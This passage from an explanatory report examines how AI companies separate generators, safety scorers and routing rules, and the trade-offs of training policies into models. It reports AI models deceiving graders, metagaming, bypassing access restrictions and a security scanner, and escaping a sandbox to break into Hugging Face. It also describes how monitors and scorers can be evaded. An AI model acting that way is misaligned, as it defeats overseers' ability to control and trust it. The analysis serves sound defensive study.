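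| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| How the company changes the policy | Rewrites a policy document | Rewrites a question |
| F1 on the separately designed categories | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Average F1 on standard text benchmarks | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| What it produces | Written reasoning and a label | A score from 0 to 1 |

Written reasoning makes gpt-oss-safeguard slower. If it writes 500 tokens before its verdict, it needs 500 sequential steps, whereas Shieldstral needs one. Shieldstral's claim of greater efficiency is based on this difference and on the model's size. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To limit this compute, it uses Safety Reasoner as the second stage of a cascade. It also sometimes runs the check in the background while the user gets the answer. This saves time but may let the user read something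 harmful before the system intervenes.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A sensible approach might be to use a model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, in the first days after a rule changes, and to train a dedicated classifier once the rule has settled and there are enough examples.

#### Do their scores support thresholds?

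The company can apply a threshold directly to Shieldstral's score, although the results described here don't show whether the scores are calibrated. A new question can change the whole distribution of scores, so the company should choose a new threshold whenever it changes the question, which requires no training. It should also keep the instruction's strictness fixed. Asking the model to flag borderline cases and lowering the threshold both make the system stricter, so if the company did both, it would be hard to tell how much each had contributed.

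gpt-oss-safeguard outputs a label, so the routing rule has no threshold to adjust. The company could run the model 20 times and use the share of runs that flag the exchange as a score, but this takes 20 times as much compute. It could also use the probabilities of the verdict tokens, but Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning pushes such scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. A company that wants gpt-oss-safeguard to be slightly stricter will probably have to reword the policy, which could change the policy's definitions when the company only wants to change its tolerance for risk.

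### Changing how good answers read

Suppose a company decides that its chatbot's answers about cancer are accurate but cold. A scorer could learn to recognise cold answers, but it couldn't write warmer ones. A routing rule that blocked every cold answer would leave users with refusals. Generating several answers and choosing the warmest would help only when the generator sometimes wrote a warm one, and it would take several times as much computation.

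If the company already has another generator that writes better answers on the subject, it can change the routing rule to send those questions there. OpenAI did this for distressed users, but only after retraining the model that would answer them. The company could also rewrite the generator's standing instructions, which needs no training and may be enough for a simple change of tone.

### Who notices when a rule is loosened?

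One objection to these rules is that they are so easy to change. A company under commercial pressure could raise a threshold in an afternoon, and few people would know. Harmless users complain when the system blocks them, while the harm from a missed violation may never come to light, so most customer pressure is towards loosening the rules. Pressure can also make them stricter, as in June 2026, when the government's intervention led Anthropic to adopt a stricter classifier.

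Fallback notices don't solve this problem. A stricter rule produces more of them and a looser rule fewer, but nobody receives a notice when the system answers a request it would have blocked the day before.

Anthropic's announcement of its August revision gives a date and lists the newly allowed subjects, but doesn't include the new constitution, the threshold or the miss rate. Companies don't always announce changes. Fortune reported that Anthropic had faced complaints earlier in 2026 after quietly changing Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said made it worse.

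Outside testing gives stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. Anthropic has also promised to give government testers early access to some new models and their safeguards, and to share safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks. Both promises leave out safeguards that Anthropic later relaxes, and the objection is strongest for those.

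The company should log every change to a threshold, along with who approved it and why. If the scores are calibrated, the log can also include how bad a missed violation is assumed to be relative to a false positive, before and after the change, so that people with no training in machine learning can dispute it. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05, for example, means treating a missed violation as 19 times as bad as a false positive instead of 49 times.

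The company can keep each version of the policy that a scorer reads and compare the versions line by line. The reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard is a less reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

A company can also loosen a policy that is built into the generator by training a new generator to refuse less, and an outsider would find that harder to inspect than a changed number or sentence. An auditor could test for either kind of loosening by running the same attacks and harmless requests before and after each change. The attacks would have to stay secret from the company's training teams, who could otherwise teach the system to block those attacks and little else.

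## When should the policy be trained into the generator?

A company should train a policy into the generator when the policy is stable and concerns how answers are written, or when the generator will run without scorers. Training also saves time on each request, because the system no longer has to generate several answers for a scorer to choose from. But training a generator against the scorer that will later check its answers can make that scorer much less useful, so the company needs another scorer that was not used in training.

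### Training as a tilt

RLHF trains the generator to write answers with high rewards, but penalises it for moving far from where it started. Gans writes the goal as maximising

average reward − λ · KL(new, old).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the trained generator gives. It is zero if training doesn't change the probabilities, and λ is the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

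The best probabilities for a prompt come from setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the total at one. The log of new over old then equals r/λ plus a constant that is the same for every answer, so

new probability = old probability × exp(r/λ) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward and Z makes the probabilities add to one. Gans calls this a tilt. It moves probability towards answers with higher rewards, but an answer that had no chance before training still has none.

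Suppose the untrained generator gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 10% of the time and a poor one (quality 0.5) the other 90%. The reward equals the quality, and λ is 0.1. The good answer's weight is 0.1 × e^9, or about 810, and the poor answer's is 0.9 × e^5, or about 134. After training, the good answer's probability is 810/944, or about 86%.

Average quality rises from 0.54 to 0.84. Always giving the good answer would raise it to 0.90, but the penalty would then be 0.23, leaving 0.67. When the good answer's probability is 86%, the penalty is 0.16, leaving about 0.68. The result depends heavily on λ. The good answer's probability reaches 45% when λ is 0.2 and 99.7% when λ is 0.05.

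The company could instead leave the generator unchanged, draw several answers to each request, and have a scorer pick the best. With a perfect scorer, the user gets the good answer if it appears at least once in n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.9^n. This is 85.0% for 18 draws and 86.5% for 19, so matching the trained generator takes 19 draws per request. If the good answer's initial probability were one in 1,000, the same training would raise it only to 5%, and matching that would take 54 draws.

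### What Gans proves about generators

Gans's argument for keeping error costs out of a scorer's training doesn't apply to generators, because RLHF is meant to change the average quality of answers. He proves separate results for generators.

If the objective is fixed and the reward equals true quality, the trained generator is at least as good as the untrained one. The tilt makes an answer more likely to exceed any given level of quality, so the average of any measure that rises with quality can't fall. This result compares one draw from each generator, so it doesn't show that training is better than drawing several answers and choosing one.

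Training can do harm when the objective changes. Suppose a medical chatbot's developer weights detail at 0.8 and caution at 0.2. A detailed answer scores 0.9 for detail and 0.3 for caution, so its reward is 0.78. A cautious answer scores 0.5 for detail and 0.9 for caution, so its reward is 0.58. If the untrained generator gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.05, the trained one gives the detailed answer 98% of the time.

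The company then reverses the weights, so the detailed answer is worth 0.42 and the cautious one 0.82. The trained generator now averages 0.43, below the untrained generator's 0.62. Choosing the best answer afterwards would give 0.82. The company would need 39 draws from the trained generator for an even chance of seeing the cautious answer at least once.

Gans proves that a loss of this kind occurs whenever two objectives have different best answers and λ is small enough. But he compares the trained generator with an ideal system that learns the current objective and finds the best answer the untrained generator could give, and the comparison ignores the effort of searching. That system would beat the trained generator even if the objective never changed, because the trained generator still occasionally gives a worse answer. So the theorem shows that training gives up options, but not that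 a company with time for only five draws and a scorer that makes mistakes would do better by keeping them.

He also assumes that training uses a single set of weights. A developer can instead train the generator to behave differently according to its input, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could refuse flagged users more strictly. The developer can then still choose between policies after training, but only those it thought of beforehand.

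His last result concerns a wrong reward. He models the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s is some irrelevant feature that raters happened to like. In his example, α is 0.6 and the generator has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
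| Bad but appealing | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average quality is 0.743. Answers with higher rewards generally have higher quality, except for the rare bad answer, which has the highest reward. As λ approaches zero, the generator gives only that answer, and average quality falls to 0.4.

Applying the tilting formula at values in between shows that moderate training helps even with this faulty reward:

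| λ | Share of bad answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise with each row of the table. Gans therefore recommends a larger λ when a company has to train the policy into the generator and doubts its objective or its reward.

Selecting an answer after generation has the same weakness if it relies on the same reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer from 100 draws would pick the bad one 87% of the time, for an average quality of 0.47. But with selection, the company can replace the faulty scorer without retraining the generator.

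### When selection isn't practical

Nineteen draws take about 19 times as much computation as one. A company with enough hardware can run them in parallel, so the user may not wait 19 times as long, but the system can't start showing an answer until it has chosen one. Gans concedes that training can be better when a system has time for only a few draws. Training is probably also better for qualities such as clarity, which matter in every answer and whose definition rarely changes.

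Separation also fails when a company publishes the generator's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the generator without the company's scorers or routing rules, so the only protection left is the policy trained into the generator. That protection is limited too, because further training can remove it.

Other policies, such as avoiding flattery, require judgement and can't be enforced with a threshold. When GPT-4o became too sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version and changed the model's standing instructions, which OpenAI describes as easy to modify but less effective than further training. It then trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward. In early tests on live traffic, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

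### Safe completions

Dangerous subjects also call for judgement about how much to say. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a question about the electrical circuit needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it opened by asking how to light the material, although both versions asked for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, so its behaviour depended on how suspicious the wording sounded.

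OpenAI trained GPT-5, the generator, on the safety of its answers. In the demonstration stage, a reasoning model read the policy for the relevant type of harm and chose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. The training examples left out the policy text, so GPT-5 had to learn to apply the policy from memory.

During reinforcement learning, one grader scored each answer's safety (s) and another scored its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward was h · s. An answer could get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The table applies this reward to a risky question, using invented scores.

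| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General principles and official guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a few details that slightly break the policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores gives serious violations no reward and bare refusals a low one, but the highest reward in this table goes to a mild violation. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to be helpful while strictly keeping to the policy, and a product of two scores doesn't guarantee that. Cubing the safety score would lower the mild violation's reward to 0.46 and give the general answer the highest reward. With either formula, training puts the trade-off between safety and helpfulness into the generator's weights, where the company can't adjust it like a threshold.

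OpenAI also changed its policy on crime from refusing requests for advice on wrongdoing to withholding answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, GPT-5 may outline the common methods of car thieves but not give a working procedure. It should still refuse to give even general information if the user states an intention to cause harm.

To test the method, the researchers trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on prompts whose purpose was unclear, and about as safe on prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly malicious. It was also more helpful on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

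That last gain comes largely from the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2, and a suitable alternative 3, so a model trained to add alternatives will score higher. The researchers also graded helpfulness only on answers they had judged safe, so the set of graded answers may differ between models.

The human ratings are better evidence, because the raters worked without OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. Raters found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

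GPT-5's reasoning model improved on o3 by more, with safety 9 points higher on prompts of unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe completion. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of the GPT-5 model's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained with safe completion was about half a point more helpful.

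These experiments compare two ways of training the generator, both without an external scorer, so they can't show whether training is better than external checks.

*ALTSTEER* (August 2026) aims for a similar result by steering. It reports that the method shifts the model's responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Distress in ChatGPT

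OpenAI used both routing and training for users in distress. It began sending sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025, then deployed a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating different models' answers, and advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

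The table shows that figure beside two other measurements. The first column compares live responses with those of the August 15 version of GPT-5. The second compares clinicians' ratings of answers to difficult conversations with their ratings of GPT-4o's answers. The third shows the share of acceptable answers from the previous and new versions of GPT-5 on automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

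| Subject | Inadequate responses in live traffic | Undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The automated tests make the improvement look larger than it is. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8% in the tests, a drop of 89%, but by only 65% in live traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would do better on cases chosen this way.

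The live figures are more relevant, but they are OpenAI's own estimates and come without sample sizes or margins of error. They also depend on OpenAI's written definition of a good response. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so what counts as inadequate is partly a matter of opinion.

These results don't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI attributes the self-harm figure to both the improved model and additional safeguards. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reports that routing also continued, now to the updated model. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o is in one way a better guide to the value of routing, because it estimates what people who had chosen GPT-4o would gain from being rerouted.

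There is still a good argument for training here, because the router has to find very rare messages. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose the default model answers 30% of such messages badly, a safer model answers 10% badly, and the router catches 80% of them. Routing would lower the failure rate to 14%. Training the default model to match the safer one would lower it to 10% without switching anyone to another model by mistake. Routing would still be useful for people who had selected an older model that OpenAI hadn't retrained.

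Training one behaviour can alter others. Between August and October, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may not come from the distress training. Changing a routing rule, however, couldn't have affected answers to requests that stayed with the same model.

By May 2026, OpenAI had extended its safe-completion approach to risks that appear gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. The company trained ChatGPT's generator to use these notes when deciding how to respond, so a question that looks ordinary by itself can get a more careful answer.

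On difficult tests spanning several consecutive conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for threats to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the absolute improvements could be large or modest. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make the generator needlessly cautious with a user, and users who don't know the summary exists can't correct it.

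### Training against the deployed scorer

Using the safety score from the company's deployed scorer as a training reward is convenient but risky, because it rewards the generator both for safe answers and for violations that the scorer misses.

Suppose a jailbreak makes 90% of the generator's answers harmful, and the scorer catches 95% of those. Of every 1,000 answers, 100 are harmless, 855 are violations that the scorer blocks, and 45 are violations that reach the user. The company then trains the generator with a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for answers that the scorer flags. Under the tilting formula with a very small λ, the 855 caught violations disappear, while the harmless answers and missed violations keep their ratio of 100 to 45. As a result, 31% of the trained generator's answers are violations that the scorer misses.

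The generator's violation rate on this attack has fallen from 90% to 31%, but the system as a whole has become more dangerous, because 31% of answers to the attack are now violations that reach the user, up from 4.5%. The company's dashboard would show no flags. Real training may turn out better if the generator learns to refuse such requests in general. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats each prompt separately.

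OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 supports parts of this argument. OpenAI warns that models can learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because successful attempts earn high rewards. Its o3 model sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, they classified 87% of o3's answers as deceptive. OpenAI included impossible tasks in the training of GPT-5's reasoning model and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them, and the figure fell to 9%. Better rewards can therefore reduce deception, although OpenAI notes that models may also learn it from pretraining text.

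Models may also consider, in their written reasoning, how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI calls this "verbalized metagaming" and has a section on it in the 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. The behaviour makes good scores from the grader harder to trust, though it doesn't necessarily mean the model has fooled the grader.

Researchers used this effect deliberately to improve CHILLGuard, the Chinese-language scorer. They rewarded a rewriting model for fooling the scorer, which led to better training examples and suggests that the rewriter had found real weaknesses. A generator rewarded for passing the deployed scorer is under similar pressure to find weaknesses, but nobody collects its successes to improve the scorer.

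None of these cases measures how much protection a deployed scorer loses when a company trains its generator against it. The loss probably depends on how long training continues, how many mistakes the scorer makes, and how easily the generator can find them.

The remedy is to keep at least one scorer out of training. In the example, a second scorer that independently caught 95% of violations would reduce the share reaching the user from 31% to about 1.6%. It would also reveal the problem by flagging answers that the training scorer had passed.

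The second scorer has to make different mistakes from the first, and training it on the first one's labels would tend to teach it the same ones. Developers should also avoid using the second scorer to choose among versions of the generator. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the fewest flags, they have selected partly for violations that scorer misses. Fresh human labels are the best check on both scorers, though they are expensive when violations are rare.

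OpenAI follows some of this advice. For instance, it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. In September 2026, it also revised the system card to identify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Safe completion needs the same care because its safety score is a reward. Computing that score with the live monitor's grader would weaken the monitor in the way described above.

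### A switch inside the generator

Some researchers want to build the safety decision into the generator while keeping it easy to read and change. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds a "safety bit" to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. Halfway through the network, a new component classifies the whole request and sets the bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The later layers generate a helpful answer or a refusal depending on the bit.

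The researchers first trained the component on 36,000 requests labelled safe or unsafe. They then took 9,000 ordinary requests and paired each with both a helpful answer, for when the bit was 1, and a standard refusal, for when it was 0. Since the request was the same in both cases, the later layers had to learn to follow the bit.

They did learn it. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. With the bit fixed at 0, the model refused everything. With it fixed at 1, it behaved almost like the original model:

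| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the model | About 32% | 99.5% |

The scorer that sets the bit is the weak part. It led the model to refuse about two-thirds of the harmless prompts, including one asking how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Its safe and unsafe training requests came from different collections, so it may have learned each collection's style as well as the danger.

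Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the original model, but this is less impressive because the model refuses so many requests. The abstract's range of 0% to 0.7% excludes the hardest of the three test sets. When attackers added a distracting suffix to requests from that set, 19% to 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for a version of Llama that the researchers had only fine-tuned on helpful answers. The added component also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36% to 24%. Feng and colleagues suspect that more varied training data would help. They haven't tested a larger model.

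Safe Transformer combines a scorer, a threshold and a two-action routing rule in one network. An operator can override the decision by setting a bit, without retraining, which ordinary refusal training doesn't allow. But the later layers learned only to help or to give a stock refusal, so changing the bit can't produce a safe completion. Published weights also remain a problem, because anyone who can run the model can set the bit to 1 and override a refusal.

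## Where does the separation break down?

A company can edit the generator, the scorers and the routing rule separately, but the parts still depend on one another. A new generator can make an old scorer inaccurate, and several scorers can miss the same attack. A scorer that judges one exchange at a time can miss a violation spread over many steps. Scorers also give no protection when somebody runs the generator without them.

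### Replacing the generator

A probe depends most on the generator, because its weights fit one network's activations. Suppose a probe reads two activations, multiplies them by 2 and −1, adds the results and subtracts 1. A dangerous sentence produces activations of 3 and 1, so the raw score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The company then trains the generator further, and the same sentence now produces activations of 1 and 3. The raw score falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12, although the sentence is just as dangerous.

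An entirely new generator may have a different number of activations, in which case the old probe can't run and engineers would notice immediately. After a small update, the old probe still runs and gives plausible scores that may be wrong, so the company has to test it every time.

When a company changes its generator, it can reuse its labelled exchanges, since the labels apply to the text. But it has to run the exchanges through the new generator to collect activations, retrain the probe, and set a new threshold. It can't finish this until the generator's weights are final, so the work may delay a release. In Anthropic's latest cascade, the probe also contributes to the final score, so a new probe requires checking both the escalation and blocking thresholds.

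A text scorer runs unchanged with a new generator, but the traffic may change. Suppose 2% of harmless exchanges are about biology, and the scorer flags 3% of those and 0.04% of the rest, for an overall false positive rate of 0.1%. Now suppose the new generator is much better at laboratory work, so biologists use it more and biology rises to 6% of harmless traffic. The false positive rate rises to 0.22%, even though the scorer is no less accurate on any subject. The share of violations may change too, which would require a new odds correction.

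Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of generator has little effect on robustness, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. This suggests that a good scorer will keep stopping attacks when the generator changes, but it doesn't show that the scorer will keep blocking the same share of harmless users.

Anthropic has also fine-tuned small Claude models as text scorers to guard larger ones, so the scorer and the generator come from the same family and probably learned from much of the same text. If that text describes a dangerous technique as routine, the generator may answer a question about it and the scorer may not flag the answer.

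The size of this effect is unclear. Anthropic's probe and text scorers made partly different mistakes, which suggests that a scorer's input matters too, but that comparison didn't include another family of models. A company could test the effect by collecting attacks that its generator failed to refuse. It would set a scorer from the generator's family and one from another family to the same false positive rate, then compare how many of the attacks each missed.

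### Scorers on unfamiliar material

A scorer can also lose accuracy when the policy changes. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to the policy they used to judge Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver. The clause makes it a violation to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, applied the policy to produce the labels used as correct answers.

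Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had no such rule in their training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of English prompts and answers, their recall was about 12 percentage points lower on the new clause than on the clauses they had learned. WildGuard, whose training did include the rule, caught 91% of these violations.

The activations of the two weaker scorers already contained much of the information they needed. When Sandoval and Topcu used probes on these activations to correct the verdicts, recall on the new clause rose to within 1.8 points of its level on the familiar ones. Recall also rose on WildGuardMix, their other test set, but a gap remained. GPT-5-Nano's labels matched human labels for about 92% of PKU-SafeRLHF, so labelling errors may have affected these figures.

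The researchers also added ten categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3. It missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the harmful material, depending on the category. The researchers had kept these categories out of their probes' training but not out of Llama Guard's, so the range shows how unevenly Llama Guard covers different harms rather than how much accuracy it loses on new ones. A company wouldn't notice the misses by tracking how often Llama Guard flags something, because missed violations count as ordinary traffic.

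Safety classifiers can also perform worse when the language, conversation length or task changes. Performance fell for Llama Guard 3 on CHILLGuard's Chinese test, for Google DeepMind's probe on attacks that built up over several turns, and for Qwen3Guard 4B on a test involving agents. These results come from different classifiers and measures, so they can't show which change lowers performance most.

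### Why agents are harder to monitor

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps without a person checking them, and those steps may amount to a violation only when taken together.

Suppose an office agent opens a customer list, copies it into a new file called "report", and emails "report" to an outside address. All three steps are common in ordinary work, so a scorer that reads each step separately gives each a p of 0.002, well below a threshold of 0.02. Together, they leak the customer list. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 would flag a lot of ordinary work. Combining the three scores afterwards wouldn't help, because a session in which the agent emailed a harmless report could have exactly the same scores. To tell the sessions apart, the scorer needs information about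 what was in the file.

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on an instruction from hours earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was looking for faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them. Posting code to GitHub is routine for a programming agent, so a scorer could recognise this as a violation only if it knew about the earlier instruction and the restrictions.

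The case also shows why timing matters. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but several people working on the same benchmark had already used the result. A scorer can stop a chatbot's answer between words, but a single action by an agent may have effects that nobody can reverse.

Reading whole sequences takes more computation. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a scorer that reads each step once processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the entire history after every step processes about five million. Storing the results of earlier processing avoids much of this repetition, and Cunningham and colleagues use that technique to limit the computation their exchange scorer needs.

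### How OpenAI monitors sequences of actions

OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model after several incidents of this kind. In July 2026, it announced that it had restored limited access with a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction or a user's instruction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the generator to remember instructions better over long sessions.

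To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no counts, and the model may not have repeated its earlier actions. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to such failures, so the test is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones.

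Users who are left to decide want the task finished. After dismissing five false alarms, they may dismiss the next warning without reading it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

By October, OpenAI had built a larger cascade for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its four layers. Probes screen the activity first. A language model then reviews what they flag, including the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with other records, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

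OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, to check for anything they miss, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the probes missed some kind of misbehaviour completely, the reviewer would have about an even chance of receiving at least one example after 14 incidents, and a 90% chance after 45. The sample can help OpenAI discover a gap in the probes, but it probably won't stop any particular incident. For its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer.

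This monitoring takes a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the version in use in August added about 20% to the computation it monitored. Anthropic estimated roughly 1% for its latest chatbot cascade, though that system's task is easier. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so a company also needs controls that limit what the agent can access.

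### When nobody runs the scorers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active during the test. A scorer can't catch violations in sessions it isn't run on, however accurate it is.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. The choice of what to monitor can matter more than the scorer's accuracy. If a monitor reads only 60% of violations and catches 95% of those, the company catches 57% of all violations. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would catch 60%, while the existing monitor would catch 95% if it read everything.

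OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was OpenAI's own reconstruction, and no one has published an independent check. A real case in September gives better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

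By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A company can't extend this monitoring to copies of a generator that other people run from published weights.

### Adding up the errors

Companies often run several scorers at once, and their false positives add up. Suppose a system has four scorers, for biology, cybersecurity, distillation and frontier-model development, and each flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. They will rarely flag the same harmless exchange, because they look for different things. Out of a million harmless exchanges, the system therefore flags almost 4,000, while a single scorer would flag 1,000. To keep the total at 0.1%, the company would have to limit each scorer's false positive rate to about 0.025%, and each would then miss more violations in its own area, which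 the other scorers aren't designed to catch.

Several scorers for the same subject can make up for one another's misses. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates, but this is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose nine attacks in ten are ordinary, and each scorer misses 2% of them. The remaining attacks are well disguised, and each scorer misses 82% of those. Each scorer's overall miss rate is then 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of attack, the share that gets past two scorers is

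0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068.

That is nearly seven times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. The table shows the share of attacks that get past every scorer.

| | One scorer | Two scorers | Three scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If errors were fully independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary and well-disguised attacks together | 10% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Well-disguised attacks only | 82% | 67% | 55% |

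The third scorer adds little because nearly everything that gets past two scorers is well disguised. The bottom row may best represent a determined attacker, who will learn which disguises work and use only those. Training the generator against one of the scorers can have a similar effect.

Still, layers can be useful without being fully independent. In the middle row, the second scorer cuts misses by about a third. If a million exchanges include 100 attacks, the second scorer stops about three more. If it also flags another 1,000 harmless exchanges, it is worth adding when a miss is at least 310 times as bad as a false positive. The company should compare this with lowering the first scorer's threshold, which might stop as many attacks with fewer false positives.

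Layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. OpenAI argues that using several layers reduces its dependence on any one of them, because the others may prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff in time. A sandbox, which isolates a model from other systems, doesn't depend on reading text correctly, so disguised text that fools a scorer won't let the model out. But a very capable agent can threaten both. OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox during one task, and in another it worked around a security scanner that had blocked it.

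### Safety cases

If the layers depend on one another, testing each one separately isn't enough. Engineers in other industries deal with this problem by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Sandoval and Topcu describe a small safety case for a single scorer. A company claims that the scorer's verdicts will agree with the company's policy at least a certain share of the time, and it keeps checking this claim as traffic changes. The claim can be true even if the whole system is unsafe, for example if agents run where the scorer can't read their actions.

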